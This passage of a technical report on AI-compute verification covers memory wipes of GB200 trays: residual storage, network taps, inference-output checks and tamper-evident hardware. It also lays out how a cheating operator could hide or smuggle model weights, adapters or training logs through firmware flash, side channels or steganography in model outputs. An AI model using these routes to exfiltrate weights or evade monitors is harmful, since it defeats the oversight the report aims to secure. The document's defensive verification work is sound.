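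The next table assumes 1 GiB of unfilled memory per tray and leaves out the slack. Its last column gives the largest leftover per tray that would keep the total at 500 GB.

| Trays that can exchange data | Total leftover | Parameters at 4 bits | Limit per tray for a 500 GB total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 GB | 2.1 billion | 500 GB |
| 18 (one rack) | 19 GB | 39 billion | 28 GB |
| 72 (four racks) | 77 GB | 155 billion | 6.9 GB |
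| 466 | 500 GB | 1 trillion | 1.07 GB |
| 25,000 | 26.8 TB | 54 trillion | 20 MB |

If all 25,000 trays can exchange data, samdorey's target of 1 GiB is more than 50 times too high to rule out storing this model, but if every rack is cut off from the others, it is far stricter than necessary. A bound for each device therefore limits the whole system only if the verifier isolates the devices or counts the total across them.

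Pieces of data that survive on separate trays can be combined once the network is running again, so isolating the trays during the wipe is not enough. The calculation therefore depends on which trays can exchange unmonitored data in normal operation.

The 18 trays of a GB200 rack share a fast internal network, NVLink, so a rack is the smallest practical unit. Cankaya suggests that for inference (running finished models), the network taps could surround pods of a few hundred accelerators, similar in size to the four racks in the table. Training needs larger units, possibly as large as the whole cluster, unless taps can also handle the much faster traffic between accelerators. So aggregation is hardest to prevent in the clusters that a limit on training would target.

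*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that inference workloads naturally have a property called compartmentalization, which frontier training cannot have, and describes protocols for checking it. If a data centre could show that its work stayed in separate compartments, the verifier might be able to apply the limit to each compartment instead of the whole site.

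Verifying computing time requires a similar calculation. Scher and Thiergart describe a data centre operator arguing that too few unverified chip hours remain for a violation, and call this a non-trivial argument for most methods of classifying workloads. A few unexplained minutes per chip also add up to a significant amount over 100,000 chips. An agreement could set system-wide allowances for both surviving memory and unverified computing time, then divide them among the machines.

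### Storing the pieces and bringing them back together

This capacity may not be easy for a prover to use, because much of it already holds contents the device needs. In the earlier example of a 64 MB firmware chip, only 24 MB was free, so a tray would need 45 such chips to hold 1 GiB. But a prover with 25,000 trays would need, on average, less than one such chip per tray to store 500 GB in total.

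Firmware chips are also too slow to serve as working memory for an AI model. At 20 million bits per second, reading 24 MB takes about ten seconds, and writing usually takes longer. A prover that saves data once a week can tolerate that delay. All the trays can read and write at the same time, so the delay does not grow with the number of pieces.

Repeated writing would not quickly exhaust the storage either, except in write-once fuses. NVIDIA rates the 40 GB store on the BlueField-3 for 30,000 write cycles, which would last more than 500 years at one full rewrite a week.

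Reassembling the pieces requires sending them over the network. Inside a group of connected trays, one 400 Gb/s port can send 1 GiB in about a fiftieth of a second, and taps at the edge of the group do not record the transfer. Moving the pieces across that edge is much harder. Cankaya and colleagues combine their taps with a gateway that is meant to remove signals hidden in the timing and headers of network packets. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes limiting the information that outgoing traffic could hide. The verifier picks outputs at random and checks how well a permitted computation predicts them, because outputs that are predicted better have less room for hidden information.

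Physical side channels bypass the wires. Cankaya considers it much more achievable to push them below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, sending the 500 GB model would take 127 years. But if the 25,000 trays formed 347 groups of four racks and each group leaked at that rate, together they could send the model in a little over four months.

### Smaller payloads

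A prover may not need a whole model. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that changes the behaviour of an existing model. In the common low-rank form, the adapter for a d × k matrix consists of two thin matrices with r × (d + k) numbers in total, where r is the rank. For d = k = 8,192 and r = 16, the adapter has 262,144 numbers, compared with 67 million in the full matrix. For a model with 80 layers and four such matrices in each, the adapter would have about 84 million numbers, or 168 MB at two bytes each.

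An adapter is useless without the model it was made for, but the agreement may allow the prover to keep that model. The prover could then reload the model openly after the wipe and take only the adapter from a hidden store.

The prover could also keep only the difference between a permitted model and a forbidden successor. If one bit per parameter could describe the change, the update to a 70-billion-parameter model would take 8.75 GB. Fine-tuning methods that reduce each step to a seed and a number need even less space. With one master seed and 4 bytes per step, a log of 100,000 steps takes 400 KB.

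Cankaya regards the use of permitted models for forbidden purposes as the hardest violation to defend against. The results of inference are often plain text, and ten million words of English take up about 60 MB before compression. The main finding of an experiment, such as which training recipe worked best, may fit on a page.

All the sizes in the table are calculated from these assumptions.

| Payload | Size | Trays needed at 1 GiB each | Time to send at 1 kilobit per second |
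|---|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint, 1 trillion parameters | 12 TB | 11,176 | 3,000 years |
| Finished model, 1 trillion parameters at 4 bits | 500 GB | 466 | 127 years |
| Finished model, 70 billion parameters at 8 bits | 70 GB | 66 | 18 years |
| One-bit update to a 70-billion-parameter model | 8.75 GB | 9 | 2.2 years |
| Adapter | 168 MB | 1 | 16 days |
| Ten million words of text | 60 MB | 1 | 6 days |
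| Log of 100,000 fine-tuning steps | 400 KB | 1 | 53 minutes |

The first three payloads need many trays, so a limit on the total can exclude them. The last three fit into a single tray and could also leave through a weak side channel before the wipe, so even a perfect wipe would do little against them.

### Whether the verifier can tolerate a remainder

Cankaya argues that a verifier can tolerate evasion that is too small to be consequential. The argument draws on the covert adversary, a concept from Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. Such an opponent cheats only if it expects to stay undetected. In Cankaya's summary, deterrence works when

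p × L > G

where p is the probability of detection, L is what the prover loses if the verifier catches it, and G is what it expects to gain. If being caught would cost the prover 20 times what the forbidden model is worth, a 5% chance of detection is the break-even point. With weekly wipes, even a 1% chance of detection each time grows to 23% over 26 weeks.

On this view, aggregation can even help the verifier. If the prover hides the 500 GB model in the firmware of 466 of 25,000 trays, inspectors who read the firmware of 100 random trays have an 85% chance of picking at least one of the 466. Spreading the model over all 25,000 trays would reduce each piece to 20 MB, but then every tray the inspectors opened would contain evidence.

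p may be lower than this suggests, for two reasons. Cankaya acknowledges that a prover can rehearse attacks in secret on a replica and use only the reliable ones, although it would still have to get past every layer of defence each time. A prover may also be able to blame a bad reading on a fault, which lowers the expected penalty for being caught.

A larger gap in the argument is that it assumes hiding data carries some risk, when many stores count as residual capacity because nobody checks them. If inspectors never open the drives' flash chips, the risk p is zero for the spare area, no matter how many trays the prover uses or how many weeks it continues. If inspectors tolerate some residual capacity, they therefore need to inspect it occasionally, even if the method is slow or destroys the part.

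Surviving data adds up across machines, which is a reason to set the byte threshold for the whole system rather than abandon it. A surviving 32-byte key can unlock a file of any size outside the boundary, and the answer to that is to control the encrypted files rather than lower the threshold. The opposing position is that no threshold in bytes is safe, both for these reasons and because a useful result may be tiny.

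Whether the verifier can tolerate some storage surviving the wipe depends first on what the agreement forbids. If it bans large training runs, the payload is probably hundreds of gigabytes. The verifier can then reasonably tolerate a remainder, provided it adds up the surviving storage across all connected trays, compares the total with the smallest checkpoint worth keeping, and inspects a sample of what remains. If the agreement forbids certain uses of permitted models, a few kilobytes may matter, and the verifier has to rely on the taps and the audits of declared work.

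It is still not known how small a harmful payload could be. Cankaya asks what scale of covert training, inference or reinforcement learning would defeat an agreement, and lists evasion through flash that nobody can erase as an open research question. A red team (people hired to play the cheating prover) could help narrow down the answer by trying to carry a training run through a series of wipes on several connected racks, with a known remainder in each tray. The test would measure how much training progress they saved and how often the inspectors caught them.

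## Shrinking the remainder and wording the claim

A verifier can often shrink the residual capacity more by removing stores from the tray than by filling or checking them. The table applies four measures, one after another, to the GB200 tray from the earlier calculation, using the same assumed sizes.

| Measure, in addition to those above it | Residual capacity per tray |
|---|---|
| None | 1,666 GB |
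| Remove the drives | 448 GB |
| Remove the BlueField cards | 22 GB |
| Cut the power without warning during the challenges | 17 GB |
| Read and compare the firmware chips | 1 GB |

The last gigabyte is the spare area of the two 8 GB flash stores assumed for the BMC and HMC.

### Trays with fewer devices

Removing the drives also shortens the wipe from more than a day to an estimated 43 minutes. samdorey asks which data centre designs would keep storage separate from the trays. In one possible design, each tray boots over the network, as the Raspberry Pi did in the trial, and reads its training data from shared storage. The storage network would then have to carry the traffic that the local cache drives used to handle.

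*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that these trays have eight drive slots, which may not all be in use. Someone could plug a drive into an empty slot after the inspection, so the verifier should block or seal any empty slots.

Removing a drive does not delete its data, so the prover still has to wipe or replace the drive before returning the tray to service. Shared storage creates the same problem on a larger scale because it can hold everything the trays have saved, so the verifier needs a record of what they write there. Cankaya expects checkpoint traffic to be so heavy that network taps would probably have to record random samples of it.

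The BlueField cards connect the tray to storage and to the management network, so an operator who permanently removes them needs simpler network cards instead. The operator can also remove unused USB controllers and expansion cards. The advantage of removal is that the verifier does not have to trust any chip, since an inspector can see that the part is gone. To keep parts from coming back unnoticed, both sides can monitor the entrances through which equipment passes. Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible within two years.

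### Changes to the firmware chips

Many flash chips have a write-protect pin. Commonly, the chip's settings mark certain addresses as read-only, and holding the pin at a fixed voltage prevents anyone from changing those settings. The verifier could compare the chip's contents with the agreed image, lock the chip, and seal the connection to the pin. For later wipes, the verifier would then need to read the chip only occasionally.

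Locking part of the flash chip does not work if the device keeps its logs there. The manufacturer would have to move the logs to a small separate chip, which the verifier would count as residual capacity. The flash chip also enforces its own lock, so a specially made chip could ignore it. The verifier should therefore test a sample of the chips or supply them itself.

Sockets would make it much easier to read or replace firmware chips. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online version of Cankaya's working paper, makes a similar recommendation for network taps, whose optical parts should be hot-swappable if inspecting them requires a laboratory. An inspector could replace a socketed firmware chip with a tested spare and take the old chip away while the tray returned to service. But a socket also lets the prover swap chips quickly between inspections, so it needs a seal or a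 camera.

If both parties built the firmware together, the agreed image would be easier to trust. Each side could compile the same source code on its own computers and check that the results are identical, and neither would have to accept unexplained blocks of data in the image. Cankaya cites CIVET, a system for verifying nuclear arms control, as a precedent. It uses jointly developed software on simple hardware to analyse detector readings from warheads, and shows inspectors only a non-sensitive conclusion.

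A server's firmware is much more complex, and many of its chips accept only images signed by the manufacturer. The parties could start with the operating system for the wipe and, if the manufacturer cooperates, the BMC firmware. They would still have to check that the chip contains the agreed image and nothing else.

### Wiping all connected trays together

If the prover wiped racks one at a time, it could move old data between them, as with the drives in a tray. samdorey plans to investigate partial or cumulative wipes, which would cover only part of each system at a time. These would save time, but the verifier would need a way to prevent such transfers.

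Wiping everything together also lets the verifier pool its challenges. The volatile memory of 25,000 trays totals 42.5 petabytes. To show with 99% confidence that no more than 50 GB was unfilled (a tenth of the 500 GB model in the previous calculation), the verifier needs about 3.9 million challenges, or 156 per tray. Calculating the expected answers would take one processor about 960 hours at samdorey's hash rate, so 40 processors could do it in a day. The slack is then 50 GB for the whole data centre, but each tray still adds the capacity of the stores that the fill missed.

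| Measure | Effect | Main cost | What the verifier relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trays without drives | Removes 1.2 TB of residual capacity per tray | More traffic to shared storage | Its inspectors |
| Trays without BlueField cards | Removes a further 426 GB per tray | Other network cards | Its inspectors |
| Write-protected firmware chips | Keeps new data out | No updates while locked; separate storage for logs | The chip's lock and the seals |
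| Socketed firmware chips | Makes reading and replacement quicker | New circuit boards | Seals between inspections |
| Jointly built firmware | Removes unexplained data from the agreed image | Development; the manufacturer's cooperation | Its own build of the image |
| Wiping all connected trays together | Prevents data from moving ahead of the wipe | All trays stop at once | Isolation from everything else |

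### Controls on the network

During the wipe, a tray must not be able to answer challenges by reading another server's memory. The 1 millisecond deadline in samdorey's test does not prevent this, because such a read takes 1 to 2 microseconds over a fast network, by Cankaya's figures. A tray could make hundreds of them before the deadline.

A local read takes only 70 to 200 nanoseconds, and a precise timer close to the tray could in principle distinguish it from a remote read. Cankaya knows of no demonstration of this at any level of a data centre network. It is simpler to unplug the tray's cables and keep only one link, to the verifier's equipment, for the challenges and answers.

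Once the trays reconnect, the prover can use any surviving data again. Traffic commitments make it harder to get the results out. In the device that Cankaya and colleagues propose, a gateway overwrites the free fields in packet headers with random numbers that both parties help to generate. It then releases the packets on a fixed schedule, which removes most signals hidden in their timing. A separate processor hashes the packets' contents and sends the hashes to the verifier. A passive splitter gives the prover a copy of this transmission, so the prover can check that it contains only the hashes.

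Therefore, neither party has to trust the other's chips. Cankaya and colleagues expect development to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but nobody has yet tested the complete design in hardware.

The largest remaining gap is in the output of the AI models. Rounding can vary slightly when a model runs on parallel hardware, so a verifier who repeats a calculation may get a different word even if the prover did not cheat. A prover can hide data by choosing among the words that this variation allows. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a detector that reduced the amount of data a prover could hide to less than 0.5% of the maximum on a 30-billion-parameter model.

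Even then, a large data centre could leak a lot of data. Cankaya and colleagues convert the result to about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). A cluster of 200,000 GPUs that produces 2,000 tokens per GPU per second could then leak 40 megabits per second. That is enough to send out the 500 GB model in about 28 hours, compared with ten minutes if the verifier did not check the outputs. The estimate assumes that the prover controls every output and runs the cluster at full capacity.

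*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) proposes closing this gap by having the prover record the details that determine the rounding. The verifier could then reproduce the output exactly, and any difference would count as a failure. Cankaya describes the emulator behind this work as a proof of concept that still needs to be faster.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes three ways to keep such checks confidential. The prover could repeat the calculation inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, or the verifier could repeat it inside one that the prover controls. The third option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs.

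None of these controls lowers the residual capacity, because none of them removes data from the trays. They also do little about incoming data. Cankaya and colleagues place no limit on information hidden in incoming prompts and files, so an encrypted copy of last week's model could return as a customer's upload. The gateway would record the upload, but the verifier would still have to recognise that it contained the model.

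A prover that restores its data also needs computing time to use it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on hidden computation from a record of power use. It leaves open how well such measurements work against a deceptive operator.

### Hardware designed for verification

Petrie and Aarne propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), in which a guarantee processor built into the hardware would monitor the accelerator and check its work against agreed rules. A secure enclosure around the hardware would show signs of tampering or, in a stronger version, respond to tampering by permanently disabling the accelerator.

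Petrie and Aarne estimate that if manufacturers add these parts to the accelerators themselves, the new hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the old in frontier AI development. If manufacturers had started when the report appeared in April 2025, this would happen between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Adding parts to existing servers would be faster, for example by replacing the BMC or a network card with a version that also acts as the guarantee processor.

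Replacing the BMC would especially help with a memory wipe, because it would swap poorly documented stores for ones whose design both parties could inspect. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests building the guarantee processor on OpenTitan or Caliptra, whose fuse maps are already public. It also suggests examining whether a firmware update could turn an existing processor into a guarantee processor. That would avoid new hardware, but Petrie and Aarne warn that auditors may find it harder to check firmware on a proprietary chip.

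Designs of this kind also add stores that keep their contents without power:

- The processor needs secret keys to sign its reports.
- It needs rewritable storage for its rules, because the parties must be able to update them.
- It needs a version counter so that nobody can go back to an older set of rules.
- If it logs the accelerator's work, the log needs space until someone collects it.

O'Gara and colleagues also list secure memory and counters that only increase among the components of hardware-enabled mechanisms. The keys and counters take up little space. An unmodified OpenTitan fuse map would add 16 KB per processor, or 1.6 GB across 100,000 accelerators with one processor each, and the prover could write to only part of it. The rules and logs are likely to need more storage.

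Petrie and Aarne require that the system can store data confidentially, which protects its keys but also prevents the verifier from checking what else is stored there. Designers could limit the problem by publishing the size of every store, keeping the rules and logs outside confidential storage, and providing a direct way to read them.

In *Guaranteeable Memory*, Petrie proposes placing a small open-source chip underneath the HBM stacks instead. The chip would observe memory traffic directly and could attest to snapshots of the memory's contents without relying on the accelerator. These snapshots might replace the erasure proof for the 750 GB of HBM in a GB200 tray, but not for the tray's other stores.

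Both parties would have to trust this chip, and Cankaya's *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* recommends giving efforts to build one a very low priority. Researchers have hidden malicious changes in a chip's doping (the traces of other elements that set its electrical properties) without altering its layout. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Redesigned hardware could still make the inventory shorter and easier to check, even if the verifier does not accept the hardware's reports.

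### Claims of increasing strength

A prover and verifier can describe the same wipe in very different ways. The table runs from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "The prover overwrote the listed stores." | The prover's logs or the devices' reports | Whether the logs and reports are true |
| "At this time, the system held at least this many bytes of the verifier's data." | A passed erasure proof, isolation and a suitable deadline | How much other memory the system has |
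| "At most R bytes of earlier data could have survived in the listed stores." | An erasure proof, confirmed capacities, and checks of firmware, fuses and volatile memory | Stores missing from the list |
| "At most R bytes could have survived inside the boundary." | All of the above, plus inspection of the trays and protection against later changes | A well-hidden store; copies outside the boundary |
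| "No complete copy of a model of S bytes survived in these trays." | All of the above, for every tray the claim names, with a total R smaller than S | Keys, smaller payloads, copies outside the boundary |
| "The system holds no earlier data." | None that a working system could provide | |

The last claim is false for any tray that can still start, because its firmware, serial numbers and fuses predate the wipe. Limiting the claim to data from the prover's workloads would still leave it unproven, because the challenges test only a sample of the memory, an inspection can miss a chip, and the verifier cannot read the spare area of a flash store through its controller.

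Wording the claim in the present tense is also a problem, because the evidence applies only to the period in which the boundary was closed. The prover can load old data from elsewhere as soon as the trays reconnect. Because the prover may have copies elsewhere, a wipe can show only that no copy of a model survived in certain machines, not that the prover has lost the model.

### A sample statement

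This statement covers the 18 compute trays of one GB200 rack after the four measures in the first table. The sizes come from the earlier example, and the dates and inspection results are invented. A real statement would need confirmed sizes for the BMC and HMC stores.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Boundary | The 18 compute trays of rack A12, with the serial numbers in Annex 1. The boundary excludes the rack's switches and power shelves, as well as the 90 drives and 36 BlueField cards that technicians removed before the wipe. |
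| Isolation | From 08:00 to 19:30 UTC on 6 March 2027, each tray had at most one data cable, which led to the verifier's equipment. |
| Time | All the filled memory held the verifier's data at the same time, from 09:00 to 09:10 UTC. The verifier then cut the power without warning. |
| Stores filled | 30.5 TB of HBM and DRAM, apart from 1 GiB in each tray. |
| Confidence | Each tray correctly answered 10,000 random challenges within 1 millisecond each. If more than 0.8 GB of the filled memory had held other data, the probability of at least one failure would have been 99% or more. |
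| Stores cleared by the power cut | The unfilled 1 GiB in each tray, the controllers' working memory, caches and registers. |
| Stores compared | Every addressable byte of the firmware chips in Annex 2 matched an agreed image or an earlier record. The readable fuses showed no unexpected changes. |
| Stores unread | The spare areas of the BMC and HMC flash stores (1.12 GB per tray), and key stores and unreadable fuses (less than 1 MB per tray). |
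| Residual capacity | At most 20.2 GB in the 18 trays together. |
| Assumptions | The inventory is complete. Inspectors photographed and X-rayed every tray and found no unlisted chip, but did not open any chips. The capacities in Annex 2 are correct. The prover cannot calculate 65,536 hashes in sequence within 1 millisecond. |
| Limits | This statement does not cover data or keys outside the boundary, or anything loaded after 19:30 UTC. |

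The result of 20.2 GB is less than a third of the 70 GB model, so the verifier can conclude that no complete copy of that model survived in these trays. It cannot rule out that a 168 MB adapter survived.

The verifier also cannot extend the conclusion to the whole data centre. If 25,000 trays each had the same remainder, the total would be 28 TB, enough for 56 copies of the 500 GB model. Nearly all of it would be in the spare areas of the BMC and HMC stores. Replacing these stores with plain flash chips, which have no controller to hide spare blocks, would reduce the total to less than 25 GB if inspectors read every chip.

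An ordinary sanitization certificate is much shorter. The website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, has a guide to reselling GPU servers that recommends four entries: the method, the completion date, the serial numbers of all components that contain data, and verification that the erasure succeeded. These entries may be enough for a buyer, and they give the seller a record for audits or lawsuits.

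The four entries leave out most of what a verifier needs. Serial numbers identify the listed components but do not show that the list is complete. A date does not show that all the stores were full at the same moment. "Verification" could mean only that someone read the drive's success message. The recommended certificate has no entry for other connected storage, unchecked stores, or the number of bytes those stores could hold.

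### Signs of an overstated claim

A reader who was not present at the wipe can still find many exaggerations in a statement:

- It refers to "all memory" but has no parts list, or lists only the product name.
- It gives a percentage without the number of bytes. Wiping 99.9% of the volatile memory in a GB200 tray leaves 1.7 GB, and in 25,000 trays it leaves 42.5 TB.
- It enters zero for a store of unknown size.
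- It reports that all the answers were correct but omits the number of challenges, the deadline or the state of the network cables.
- It counts a drive as clean because the drive reported a successful erase, or because someone destroyed an encryption key.
- It treats a valid signature or attestation report as proof of everything on a firmware chip.
- It gives the residual capacity of one tray and draws a conclusion about the whole cluster.
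- It presents a projection, such as samdorey's figure of less than 1 GiB of unwiped memory, as a measurement.
- It mentions that technicians removed drives or cards but not where those parts are now.
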